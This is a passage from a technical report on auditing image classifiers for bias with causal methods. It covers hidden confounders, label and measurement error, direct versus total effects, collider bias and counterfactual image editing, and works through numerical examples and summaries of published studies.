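The calculation can also be far off if the effects aren't additive. Suppose the backdrop raises the model's output by 0.4 for young people and lowers it by 0.4 for old people. Suppose also that among the young, the backdrop is 40 percentage points more common in images with glasses than in those without, while among the old it is equally common in both. If 60% of the people are young, the backdrop's average effect is 0.08 and the average difference in its frequency is 0.24, so the formula gives a bias of about 0.02. The actual bias is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, about five times as large.

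### Unlabelled cues in photographs

Photographs of men and women differ in many features that nobody would think to label. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained networks to predict the perceived gender of people in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. They then hid parts of each picture and trained and tested the networks again. They measured how well each network told the two labels apart by its AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing.

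| What the model received from each COCO image | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The scene, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
| A list of which of 80 kinds of object were present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Only the rectangle, showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
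| The average red, green and blue of the image | 58.0% |

Meister and colleagues think average colour predicts the gender label because many of the people labelled male are on grassy sports fields, while many of those labelled female appear in close-up. Women also take up 18% of the picture's area on average, compared with 13% for men. Some of these cues are shared between datasets, since a network trained on COCO scenes with the people covered reached 60.7% on OpenImages.

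These results concern δ, the sensitivity-analysis term for the difference in how often a feature occurs. They don't show that any particular classifier responds to grass or picture colour, and Meister and colleagues make no causal claims. They also didn't check how much of the difference remains after balancing on other attributes. Cropping could explain some of it, since a tightly cropped portrait has less background than an everyday scene. Still, they call it futile to control for all possible differences, so an auditor with forty labels has probably missed some.

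Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, looked for signs of such cues in networks trained on celebrity photographs from CelebA. They used attention maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affect a network's output, and compared the map for one attribute with the map for another. If M₁ and M₂ are two maps, each scaled so that its values sum to 1, the score is

Σ M₁M₂ / Σ ((M₁ + M₂)/2)²

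with both sums taken over the positions in the image. Identical maps score 1 and maps that don't overlap score 0.

Blond hair and wavy hair are about equally correlated with the label "male" in the networks' predictions (0.34 and 0.37 in absolute value). But the map for blond hair overlaps more with the map for "male" (0.72, against 0.65 for wavy hair). To find out why, the researchers trained new networks on subsets of the photographs in which the correlation between hair and gender ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. For wavy hair, the overlap shrank as the correlation weakened, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.8. For blond hair, the overlap didn't change significantly. Serianni and colleagues suggest that an unlabelled feature links blond hair with gender in a way that rebalancing the labels doesn't remove. They note that earlier work on CelebA found hidden biases involving hair length and the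 amount of visible hair.

The researchers haven't identified the feature, however, and there is a simpler explanation. The two maps may overlap only because hair surrounds the face, in which case a network that recognised blond hair without using gender at all would also give a constant score. This kind of overlap can happen, as the map for eyeglasses overlaps strongly with the one for "male" (0.86) even though the two predictions are only weakly correlated. When the researchers trained networks to recognise gender using only photographs of people in eyeglasses, the networks relied mainly on the mouth. The researchers concluded that the two attributes depend on different features in the same place. Attention maps show only location, so they can't separate the colour of hair from its length.

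### Searching for hidden causes

Labels and outputs sometimes provide evidence of a hidden cause, though they can't always reveal it. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply causal discovery, which tries to infer from patterns of association which variables cause which. Their method needs only the labels and the model's predictions, and it allows for unmeasured causes.

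They use an established algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference). It begins with a graph in which every label is joined to every other label and to the output. It deletes the edge between two variables if they are independent of each other among images that agree on some set of the other variables. It then uses the pattern of independences to decide where the arrowheads go. Sani and colleagues add only the rule that the output can't cause anything in the image. An edge between an attribute and the output can then take three forms:

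| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| attribute → output | The attribute is a cause of the output |
| attribute ↔ output | The attribute is not a cause, and an unmeasured feature influences both |
| attribute o→ output | The attribute is a cause, or there is unmeasured confounding, or both |
| no edge | The two are independent given some set of the other labels |

The algorithm relies on two main assumptions. The Markov condition requires variables to be independent wherever the true causal graph implies that they are. Faithfulness requires every independence in the data to come from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose glasses raise the output by 0.16, while the backdrop lowers it by 0.4 and is 40 percentage points more common in images with glasses. The two effects cancel, so glasses and output look independent and the algorithm wrongly deletes the edge between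 them.

In a simulation, Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images containing combinations of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles raised the chance that the correct answer was 1, from 38% with neither to 98% with both. Rectangles did not affect the answer, but they were more common in images with circles or horizontal bars. The researchers trained a network on the images, and it was right for 81% of 2,000 new ones. They then left out the circle labels and ran the algorithm on the other three labels and the network's predictions.

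The resulting graph had a double-headed arrow between rectangle and output, which correctly indicates a hidden cause. Among images that all have a vertical bar, or all lack one, horizontal bars are unrelated to the output. But horizontal bars tend to appear with rectangles, so if rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would be associated with it too. Rectangles therefore aren't a cause. They are still associated with the output, and the output can't cause rectangles to appear in the image, so something unlabelled must cause both. Reweighting the images on the two kinds of bar would have left a difference between images with and without rectangles, but wouldn't have shown that circles were responsible.

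The vertical bar is a cause, but the algorithm marked it only as a possible cause (o→). It needs further evidence to mark a feature as a cause (→). In the portraits, for example, age affects whether people wear glasses. If a hidden feature influenced both glasses and the output, it would usually be associated with age among people who wear glasses, because the young ones are more likely to wear them for some reason other than age. Age would then be associated with the output in that group. If it isn't, the algorithm can conclude that glasses are a cause.

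This reasoning fails in the two-model example. The backdrop is equally common at both ages among people with glasses, and also among people without them, so age is unrelated to either model's output within each group. With only the rule that Sani and colleagues added, the algorithm would mark glasses as a possible cause of both models' outputs, which is correct but doesn't tell the models apart. If the auditor also specified that glasses can't change a person's age, the algorithm would draw a plain arrow from glasses to the output for both models, which would be wrong for Model 2. The faithfulness assumption rules out this example as a coincidence, since a hidden confounder would rarely produce exactly 70% and 30% at every age. But in a test set of a few hundred images, the algorithm can't distinguish exactly equal percentages from roughly equal ones.

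### Birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues also analysed two networks trained on real images. The first sorted photographs of birds into nine groups and was right about 87% of the time. The researchers combined the data's 312 yes-or-no labels into 26 attributes because many combinations of labels rarely occurred. They resampled the 3,538 images fifty times and ran the algorithm on each sample. It most often identified wing shape and wing pattern as causes or possible causes of the output, followed by tail shape. Working with labels has the advantage of separating a wing's shape from its pattern, which methods that highlight important regions of a picture can't do.

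The second network looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays and was right about 75% of the time on a small test set. The data consisted of 120 images with pneumonia and 119 without, along with labels for seven other findings. Across a hundred resamples, the most stable edges to the output came from infiltration, effusion and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

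The X-ray result is weaker than it seems. As controls, the researchers chose images whose reports listed no findings, so none of the seven findings could appear in a control. Any network that separated the two groups, even by a difference between scanners, would therefore have produced outputs associated with the more common findings. The researchers also set aside the edge types that represent selection, although they had selected the images by diagnosis.

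In both experiments, the stability figures count → and o→ edges together, so a high figure doesn't mean that the algorithm ruled out hidden confounding. The true causes are also unknown. Sani and colleagues suggest checking the results with realistic edits, for example by adding an effusion to an X-ray and rerunning the network.

### Testing whether a classifier uses a feature

A group at the University of Jena asks a narrower question. In 2020, Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test of whether a feature is relevant to a trained classifier, which requires neither retraining nor access to the network's internal calculations. The test asks whether the feature and the prediction are independent among images with the same correct label:

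feature ⟂ prediction | correct label

If the data contradict this independence, the researchers conclude that the classifier uses information in the feature. They hold the correct label fixed because a feature and a prediction can be associated just because both are related to that label. For example, ripe cauliflowers have larger heads, so the predictions of any classifier that recognises ripe cauliflowers will be associated with head size.

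Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, applied the test to networks that predict from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest, examining eight features in 194 test images. No test of conditional independence is reliable for every kind of data, so they used three. The basic network appeared to use head diameter, image brightness and recording date. An adjusted version, which reverses predictions that seem unreliable, appeared to use head diameter and brightness but not the date. Neither appeared to use the plant's position in the field, its overall diameter or the amount of weeds. A network trained only on everyday photographs appeared to use none of the eight features.

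These results are evidence of what the networks respond to only if the correct label accounts for all the confounding. That assumption fails for Model 2 if being a professor is unrelated to glasses and backdrops. People with glasses still score 0.16 higher on average, both among professors and among everyone else, so the test finds that Model 2 uses glasses. This is true in a weak sense, because the backdrop contains information about glasses, but adding or removing glasses would not change the model's scores.

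The finding on head diameter has the same ambiguity. Penzel and colleagues point out that leaves often hide the head of a cauliflower, and they think the network estimates the head's size from what is visible. It may equally respond to some aspect of the leaves that accompanies a large head, without representing head size. Brightness and recording date are also associated with each other, probably through the weather, so the network may use only one of them, or neither.

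The test can also miss a feature that a classifier depends on. If a classifier uses only head size and is always right, its predictions don't vary among plants with the same correct label, so the test can't find an association between them and any feature. With 194 images, the test could also miss a feature with a small effect. Penzel and colleagues supplement the test with plots of the output against each feature, separately for ripe and unripe plants, and state that the plots aren't causal explanations.

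### Wrong age labels

So far the labels have been correct. In the first version of the glasses example, the model classified 20% of young people and 60% of old people as professors, and balancing on age correctly gave 0. Now suppose annotators mislabel the age group in 20% of the images, at random.

| Group, by the annotators' labels | Truly young | Truly old | Called "professor" |
|---|---|---|---|
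| Glasses, "young" | 80 | 60 | 37.1% |
| Glasses, "old" | 20 | 240 | 56.9% |
| No glasses, "young" | 400 | 20 | 21.9% |
| No glasses, "old" | 100 | 80 | 37.8% |

The annotators labelled 560 people young and 440 old. With those proportions, the weighted mean is 0.56 × 0.371 + 0.44 × 0.569 = 0.459 with glasses and 0.56 × 0.219 + 0.44 × 0.378 = 0.289 without. The adjusted difference is 0.17, although glasses have no effect. The difference was 0.233 before balancing, so the weights removed only about a quarter of it.

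A balance check would not detect the problem, because exactly 44% of each weighted group is labelled "old". But 65% of the weighted group with glasses is actually old, compared with 22% of the group without. The bias is again the effect of age on the output (0.4) times the remaining difference of 42 points. Lower error rates also cause bias. The adjusted difference is 0.06 when 5% of the labels are wrong and 0.11 when 10% are wrong. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the difference returns to 0.233, the same as without age labels.

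If the auditor knows the error rate and the errors are random, the auditor can correct the table. Of the 400 people with glasses, annotators labelled 260 old. If n is the true number of old people among the 400, then 0.8n + 0.2(400 − n) = 260, so n is 300. The model called 200 people with glasses professors, and annotators labelled 148 of those 200 old. The same equation gives the true number of old people among them as (148 − 0.2 × 200) / 0.6 = 180, which is 60% of the 300. Repeating these calculations for people without glasses restores the original table and an adjusted difference of 0.

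The auditor could estimate the error rate by comparing a sample of the labels with the people's recorded ages. The repair fails if annotators misjudge age more often when someone wears glasses, unless the auditor estimates separate rates for people with and without glasses. It also fails if the errors depend on something else the model responds to, such as grey hair.

Errors in the label for the attribute under study usually have the opposite effect and hide a real difference. If half the people in a balanced test set wear glasses and annotators get 20% of the glasses labels wrong at random, 20% of each labeled group belongs in the other. A real difference of 0.10 then shrinks to 0.06.

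### Balancing with measurement error

Some image features are quantities, such as brightness, head angle or age in years, and annotators or software measure them imprecisely. Wen and Yan (2024), in *Covariate balancing with measurement error*, analyzed how this imprecision affects entropy balancing and the covariate balancing propensity score. They assume that each measurement is the true value plus an error that averages zero and is independent of everything else.

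Both methods then balance the measured values exactly, but not the true ones. Entropy balancing gives an image with measured value x* a weight proportional to e^(θx*), where θ is the number that makes the measured averages agree. If θ is positive, images with high measurements count for more, including those that measure high only because of error. With normally distributed errors of variance σ², the average error in the reweighted group is θσ², so the average of the true values misses its target by that amount, however much data is collected.

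Wen and Yan confirmed this in simulations with 50,000 records. By a common rule of thumb, two groups are unbalanced if their averages differ by more than 0.25 standard deviations. The difference in true values passed that limit once the error variance exceeded about 8% of the variance of the true values. At 50%, the difference was about 0.88 standard deviations. A second variable, measured without error, stayed perfectly balanced at every level of error.

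They propose four corrections to entropy balancing:

- Corrected entropy balancing (CEB) subtracts the expected contribution of the errors from the quantity that the method minimises. The analyst must know how the errors are distributed, or assume it.
- Bias-corrected entropy balancing (BCEB) first finds θ in the ordinary way, then uses an approximate formula to undo the effect of the errors on it. The formula assumes normal errors of known variance.
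- CEB-HL estimates the influence of the errors from repeated measurements of the same item, and assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely.
- CEB-HW also needs repeated measurements but assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. It calculates the weights from one measurement and checks the balance on another, so that an error in the first doesn't count towards the balance.

They also outline a correction for the covariate balancing propensity score. To compare the four, they simulated 2,000 records at a time with a true effect of 10. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect when the measurement errors had a variance of 0.5.

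| Measurement errors | No correction | CEB | BCEB | CEB-HL | CEB-HW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −6.10 | 0.49 | −0.03 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Uniform | −5.92 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Skewed | −7.01 | −3.27 | −3.16 | −3.38 | 0.22 |
| Heavy-tailed | −7.20 | −4.16 | −3.97 | −2.77 | 0.35 |

Without correction, the method missed more than half of the effect. All four corrections did well with normal and uniform errors, but only CEB-HW stayed close to the true effect on average when the errors were skewed or heavy-tailed (sometimes very large). CEB's assumption of normal errors was wrong in those two cases. But with heavy-tailed errors, the CEB-HW estimates varied so much between simulations that their mean squared error was 59.6, slightly worse than the 57.7 without correction. An auditor with a single test set would therefore gain little from using CEB-HW on such errors.

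On real data, the corrections made less difference. Wen and Yan estimated how a rise in immune-cell counts after HIV treatment relates to AIDS-related events within twelve months. Ordinary entropy balancing gave a reduction of 13.4 percentage points, and the corrected methods gave 14.3 to 14.6. The true effect is unknown, so these figures show only how much the corrections changed the estimate.

The corrections don't carry over directly to yes-or-no labels such as "old", because the error in these labels depends on the true value, since a true 1 can only be mislabeled as 0 and a true 0 as 1. For such labels the auditor needs error rates, as in the repaired table.

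Repeated measurements of a feature are easier to get in an image audit than in medicine, because several people can rate the same photograph. But the raters' errors must be independent. If heavy makeup makes someone look younger to all of them, their ratings will agree closely, and the auditor will underestimate the error.

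## Which effect of an attribute is meant

Even with a correct label for every feature that matters, an auditor has to decide which labels to balance. The choice depends on which effect of an attribute the auditor wants to measure, so two auditors can balance the same portraits differently and both be right.

Suppose a model returns 0.7 for anyone with grey hair and 0.2 for everyone else. In the test set, 80% of old people and 10% of young people have grey hair. The mean output is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 for old people and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 for young people, a difference of 0.35. If age has no confounders, 0.35 is the total effect of age, meaning the average change in output if people aged and their hair turned grey as often as it usually does.

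Another auditor balances on grey hair. Old and young people with grey hair both get 0.7, and old and young people without it both get 0.2, so the adjusted difference is 0. This is the direct effect of age, the part that doesn't pass through hair colour. In a graph with one arrow for each cause,

age → grey hair → output

balancing on grey hair blocks the only route from age to output.

Someone who wants to know how the model will treat her in thirty years needs the effect of 0.35, while an engineer who suspects that the model has learned to recognise wrinkles needs the effect of 0. If the model did respond to wrinkles, an auditor studying grey hair would have to balance on age, because old people have more of both. Which of the two labels is studied and which is balanced therefore depends on the question.

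The total effect also depends on how common grey hair is in each age group. If half of the old people with grey hair dyed it, only 40% of old people would have grey hair, and the total effect of age would fall to 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15 without any change to the model.

### Holding hair colour fixed

A direct effect can have several values. Suppose that all old people and no young people have wrinkles, and that a second model adds 0.5 for grey hair, and 0.2 for wrinkles if the hair isn't grey. Ageing someone without changing their hair then adds 0.2 if the hair isn't grey and nothing if it is. Statisticians call these controlled direct effects, one for each hair colour. The natural direct effect averages them over the hair colours people would have anyway. With the hair of the young it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and with the hair of the old it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Reweighting to the mix in the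 test set, where 55% of people don't have grey hair, gives 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11.

A dispute about university admissions shows what else can go wrong. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) re-examines data on the 12,763 people who applied to graduate school at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. But the original investigators found no significant difference within departments, and they attributed the overall gap to women applying more often to departments that were hard to get into. They concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

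Comparing men and women within departments balances on a consequence of sex, just as the second auditor balanced on a consequence of age. The statistician William Kruskal objected that this comparison leads to wrong conclusions if something unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

The same thing can happen with portraits. Suppose 10% of people at each age are in theatrical costume with a grey wig, and nobody has labelled the costumes. Another 70% of the old are naturally grey, but no other young people have grey hair. The model adds 0.5 for grey hair and 0.2 for a costume. Among people with grey hair, every young person is in costume but only one in eight old people is, so the old score 0.175 lower. Age makes no difference among people without grey hair, and 45% of the test set has grey hair, so the adjusted difference is about −0.08, as if looking old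 lowered the output. The raw difference is still 0.35, which is the correct total effect because costumes are equally common at both ages. An auditor can therefore get the total effect right from data that give a misleading direct effect.

Bhadane and colleagues look for evidence of a direct effect that holds up even with such a hidden cause. Let S be sex, D the department and A the admission decision. If sex has no direct effect on admission, and nothing confounds sex with the other two, every department d must satisfy an inequality that Judea Pearl published in 1995:

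Σ_a max_s P(A=a, D=d | S=s) ≤ 1

Data that violate the inequalities are evidence of a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that when sex and admission have two values each, any data that satisfy the inequalities could have come from a process with no direct effect, so no stricter test is possible using only these three variables.

The test would have little power in the grey-hair example, where age takes the place of sex and hair colour takes the place of department. If the model outputs only yes or no, the sum for grey hair can't exceed 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, whatever the model does. For other hair, the sum can reach 1.1. But even if the model never output yes for young people without grey hair, it would have to output yes for more than half of the old people without it before the sum passed 1.

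### One table for every attribute

An auditor with many labels may want to balance all of them at once and report a difference for each. Suppose the model adds 0.5 for grey hair, 0.1 for glasses and 0.05 for wrinkles. Suppose also that 60% of old people and 20% of young people wear glasses. Wrinkles again correlate with age and have no label.

| Attribute | Difference after balancing the other two | Total effect |
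|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Glasses | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Old age | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The total effect of age is 0.44, made up of 0.05 directly, 0.35 through grey hair and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 through glasses. Ageing someone would therefore change the output almost as much as turning their hair grey, although a reader of the middle column would conclude that age matters least.

Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table of a medical article often lists such results side by side. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Smoking and age may affect both, so the researchers put all three into one regression. If the causal graph is right, the coefficient for HIV describes its total effect on stroke. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect smoking has by making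 infection more likely, and the coefficient for age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

They then add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. The estimate for HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the path from the unmeasured cause to HIV. The estimates for smoking and age are now biased. The age estimate is biased for the same reason as in the costume example, with smoking in place of grey hair.

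DAGitty's online tutorial *The Table 2 Fallacy* warns that usually at most one coefficient in a regression is a total effect. The table above is an exception. Its figures for grey hair and glasses are both total effects because neither attribute affects the other. It is safer to analyse each attribute separately, with its own list of variables to adjust for, as Westreich and Greenland recommend for total effects.

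The problem also affects how to read the face-grid experiment of Balakrishnan and colleagues. Their regression included gender, facial hair and makeup, so its coefficient for gender describes a difference between men and women with the same facial hair and makeup, not the effect of everything that usually changes with gender.

When someone enters values into a model directly, changing one doesn't change the others. For example, typing a higher age into the Parkinson's network from Khademi and Honavar's study doesn't change the voice measurements. An input's total and direct effects are therefore the same, and it makes sense to hold all the other inputs fixed. The two effects can differ when the attributes describe a person or a scene, because one attribute can then change another.

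### Balancing on a common consequence

Adding labels can also create a difference where there was none. Suppose that glasses and suits are each in half of 1,000 portraits and are unrelated. A model adds 0.4 for a suit and ignores glasses, so the raw difference for glasses is 0, which is correct. Annotators have also labelled who "looks professional". They gave this label to 10% of people with neither glasses nor a suit, 50% of people with one of the two, and 90% of people with both. In a graph:

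glasses → looks professional ← suit → output

| Group | Suit | No suit | Share in suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks professional, glasses | 225 | 125 | 64% |
| Looks professional, no glasses | 125 | 25 | 83% |
| Doesn't look professional, glasses | 25 | 125 | 17% |
| Doesn't look professional, no glasses | 125 | 225 | 36% |

People without glasses who look professional usually look that way because they wear a suit. Suits are therefore 19 percentage points less common among people with glasses in both halves of the table. An auditor who balances the data on the label gets an adjusted difference of −0.19 × 0.4 = −0.076 for a model that ignores glasses.

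The bias can also arise without weights. If the portraits came from a website that accepts only professional-looking people, the raw difference in that collection would be −0.076. Selection can distort comparisons between groups of patients in the same way.

Statisticians call a variable with two arrows pointing into it a collider. Its causes, if otherwise unrelated, become correlated only when someone holds the collider fixed or selects data by it. The auditor can avoid this problem by leaving the collider's label out of the reweighting, whereas the problem of an unlabelled backdrop is solved by adding a label.

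The correct label can be a collider. CelebA's attractiveness labels are annotators' opinions, which may depend on both smiling and makeup. Among people labelled attractive, those without makeup might then smile more often, and a model that responded only to smiling would give different outputs for people with and without makeup. If the label depends on the attributes, any comparison among images with the same correct label has this weakness, including comparisons of false-positive rates and the Jena group's test of whether a classifier uses a feature.

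### Effects on output and on error

Age can also change the correct answer. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) distinguish a classifier's prediction from the attribute it predicts in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. The image causes the prediction, but a person's real age is one cause of the image. If someone makes a face look old, a good age classifier should change its answer, so a large effect of age on the output is a sign that the classifier works.

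A gender classifier's output can depend on gender when its error rate doesn't, and vice versa. Suppose the output is 1 for "female" and 0 for "male". If a classifier is always right, changing a face from male to female changes its output by 1, the largest possible effect, but its error rate stays at 0. If a classifier calls everyone male, the same change has no effect on its output but raises its error rate from 0 to 1. An auditor who reported only the effect on output would report no effect of gender for the second classifier, even though it misclassifies every female face.

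When a classifier predicts attractiveness, the correct answer is an opinion about a picture, so it isn't clear in advance whether ageing the face changes that answer. Measuring the effect of ageing on error would require annotators to rate the aged picture too.

### Balancing the training data

Engineers also balance training images, hoping that the model won't learn to use the wrong feature. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) studies when this works. Its results concern training data, whereas the auditor here reweights test data for a fixed model.

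In their notation, Y is the correct label and Z a feature that the model shouldn't rely on. They give each training example the weight

P(Y) · P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

which is the stabilized weight with the correct label in the place of the attribute. After weighting, Y and Z are independent.

They prove that this is enough under two conditions. For a model that recognises animals, where Z is the type of background, the first condition is that the animal's own appearance is unrelated to the background among pictures in the balanced data with the same correct label. The second is that the rest of the picture adds nothing to the prediction once the animal's appearance is known. The best model for the balanced data then has the same average loss however strongly animals and backgrounds are associated in new pictures, and no model does better on them. A real network also has to come close to that best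 model, which balancing can't guarantee.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a strip of coloured noise at the top. The networks had to tell small digits from large ones, and in the unbalanced training data the colour usually indicated the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on new images in which the colour didn't indicate the answer. The worst group is the combination of digit size and colour on which the network had the lowest accuracy.

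| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the answer | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced on colour | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced on colour, with a second misleading mark | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, but colour depends on both Y and Z | 67% | 0% |

Balancing worked in the simple case. It failed when the answer was also correlated with a green cross that the balancing did not cover. It failed completely when the answer and the unwanted feature jointly determined the colour, because no part of the colour then depended on that feature alone.

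They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. Balancing blond hair and gender raised accuracy in the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Further tests suggested that another confounder caused the remaining gap. This fits Serianni and colleagues' suspicion that an unlabelled feature links blond hair with gender, though neither study has identified it.

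Schrouff and colleagues also prove that balanced data need not follow the causal graph with the unwanted path removed, because balancing can create new dependencies. This matters for test data as well, since people often think of balancing as erasing one arrow from the graph and leaving the others alone.

Their example is online reviews that readers rate as helpful or unhelpful. Suppose two product categories have the same number of reviews, and half of the reviews in each are well written. Readers in the first category are generous and rate 90% of the well-written reviews and 70% of the others as helpful. Readers in the second are strict and rate 40% of the well-written reviews and none of the others as helpful. An engineer reweights the reviews so that half are helpful in each category. This gives more weight to the helpful reviews in the strict category, all of which are well written.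 By weight, well-written reviews now make up 69% of the strict category and 41% of the generous one. The reweighting has removed the link between category and rating but created one between category and writing quality.

Both the writing and the readers' generosity affect the rating, so this is the same bias as with the professional-looking portraits. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone trains a model on the reviews, and an auditor who gave test data these weights would create the same link.

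### Changing an attribute together with its consequences

Image editing raises the same question as balancing. An auditor who makes a face look older must decide whether the hair should also turn grey. If greying follows from age, it is part of age's total effect, but changes that the editing tool makes by accident are errors. Some methods therefore use a causal graph to work out how changing one attribute affects the others before they produce the image.

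Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma built an early version in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020). Their system compresses a photograph into a list of numbers that should capture everything except the labelled attributes. It then changes the chosen attribute and uses the graph to update the attributes that depend on it. A generator produces a new face from the numbers and the updated attributes.

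In one experiment, the graph had arrows from age to grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline, with probabilities estimated from CelebA. Dash and colleagues changed people from young to old and compared the answers of a classifier that predicts attractiveness. Their score is

P(changes to attractive) − P(changes to unattractive)

which equals the change in the share of faces that the classifier calls attractive. It was −0.136 for making young people old and 0.087 for making old people young. They compared each new face with a reconstruction by the same generator instead of the original photograph, which should cancel some of the generator's flaws.

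These are estimates of total effects, so they don't show how much of the drop came from grey hair. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the score. Dash and colleagues claim that a classifier with a score of zero meets a formal definition of fairness, which requires that changing the attribute not change the output for any person, but this doesn't follow. In their comparison, brightening the pictures changed 19% of the classifier's answers, but the score was −0.001 because about as many answers changed to "attractive" as to "unattractive".

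Bjøru and colleagues use a similar chain for their explanations. A causal model links named attributes, a generator turns the attributes into a picture, and the classifier labels the picture. They ask how often changing an attribute would be enough to reverse the classifier's answer. For example, of the people without grey hair whom an age classifier calls young, it would call 31.8% old if their hair were grey. Adding glasses would be enough for 0.2%. Making the person old would be enough for 97.2% of the young people whom the classifier calls young.

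For one woman in CelebA, the direct and total effects of age differ. When the researchers aged her face without adding grey hair or glasses, the model still classified her as young. When they also added grey hair, glasses or both, it classified her as old. Age therefore had no direct effect on the prediction. The total effect also includes the chance that she would have grey hair or glasses if she were old, and with that included, the probability of the prediction "old" was 12.1%.

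Calculating such a probability for one person requires more than a table of frequencies, because the causal model has to specify who would go grey in old age. In the researchers' model, 77.4% of people never would, 15.1% would only if they were men, and 7.1% would whatever their gender. Other divisions could produce the same frequencies in the photographs, so the researchers also calculated the range of probabilities that the data and the graph allow. For this woman, the range was 12.1% to 13.8%.

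Across many faces, the graph sometimes mattered little. Making people old was enough to change the classifier's answer for 96.6% of them when their hair and glasses stayed the same, and for 97.2% when those changed as the graph implies. The graph mattered more for makeup and attractiveness. In the researchers' graph, makeup makes eyebrows look more arched and noses more pointed. Among young women without makeup whom a second classifier called unattractive, adding makeup was enough to change the answer for 41.0% with these effects and 35.3% without them.

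The results depend heavily on the graph. The researchers learned it partly from CelebA, with a language model's help in choosing the direction of the arrows. They made age and gender independent, although the two are correlated in the photographs, because they considered the correlation an accident of how the photographs were collected. The generator was also trained on CelebA, and its pictures of people with grey hair were comparatively poor, which may have contributed to the large effect of grey hair.

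Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because direct effects depend on which attributes have labels. If age is the only label, its whole effect counts as direct. If grey hair and glasses have labels too, part of the effect passes through them, and if every visible feature has a label, no direct effect remains. The total effect is the same in all three cases. Auditors therefore have good reason to list the attributes they hold fixed, but they needn't avoid direct effects. An engineer who asks whether a model responds to wrinkles is asking a clear question that the total effect of age doesn't answer.

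### The same face with another gender

So far, this report has treated an attribute as separate from its consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this separation fails for social categories. Anyone who draws a graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department assumes that sex is a trait people have independently of the things it causes, and that someone could change the arrow without changing what sex means. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society.

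Chess shows the difference between causing something and being part of it. Under the rules, an attack on a king that can't escape is checkmate, not an event that causes checkmate a moment later. It makes no sense to ask how the game would have gone if the position had been the same but not checkmate, unless someone changes the rules.

For a face, the auditor likewise has to decide what "the same face with another gender" means. People judge gender from the jaw, hair, makeup and clothes, among other things. If the auditor holds all of these fixed, nothing is left to change, so the direct effect of gender is zero for every model, even one that treats men and women very differently. Reweighting to balance all of these features also fails, because the images of men and women don't overlap enough on them.

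Researchers who draw causal graphs of faces disagree about whether to include gender. Dash and colleagues left it out of their graphs because people perceive it inconsistently, and they called an earlier graph with an arrow from gender to smiling problematic. Bjøru and colleagues include that arrow in their own graph and defend it as shorthand for a longer process, in which society's expectations of men and women shape how often a person smiles. They place those expectations between gender and smiling, whereas Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would count them as part of gender.

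Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams that show what makes up a group instead of what it causes. Such a diagram would help people ask how a group's social meaning would change if some of its features were different. That question is about society, and answering it wouldn't give an auditor a number for a particular classifier.

A classifier receives pixels, not social categories, so the effect of a specific change to an image is well defined. But the effects of several different changes could each be reported as the effect of making a face look more feminine. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to its score for a narrow jaw, 0.20 for makeup and 0.10 for long hair. Narrowing a wide jaw raises the score by 0.05. Adding makeup as well brings the increase to 0.25, and lengthening the hair too brings it to 0.35.

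The Berkeley case can be handled similarly. Bhadane and colleagues quote a thought experiment by Pearl in which women keep their choice of department but change the sex stated on the application form. Only the form changes, so nobody has to imagine the same woman as a man. The effect of the stated sex on the committee's decision is well defined even if sex has no single meaning.

The reply works less well for perceived gender as a whole. An auditor could define perceived gender as the gender most annotators see, but many different edits to an image would change what they see, and a model may respond differently to each edit. As with thick and thin frames for glasses, the effect has no definite value until the auditor specifies the edits.

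Even a precise description doesn't settle whether a model discriminates. A hiring model might ignore the jaw but give lower scores to people who wear makeup, and an audit that changed only the jaw would find no effect. That result would rule out sex discrimination only if makeup doesn't count as part of gender. Auditors have to decide whether it does before choosing what to edit or balance.

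## Where balanced estimates have been checked against known effects

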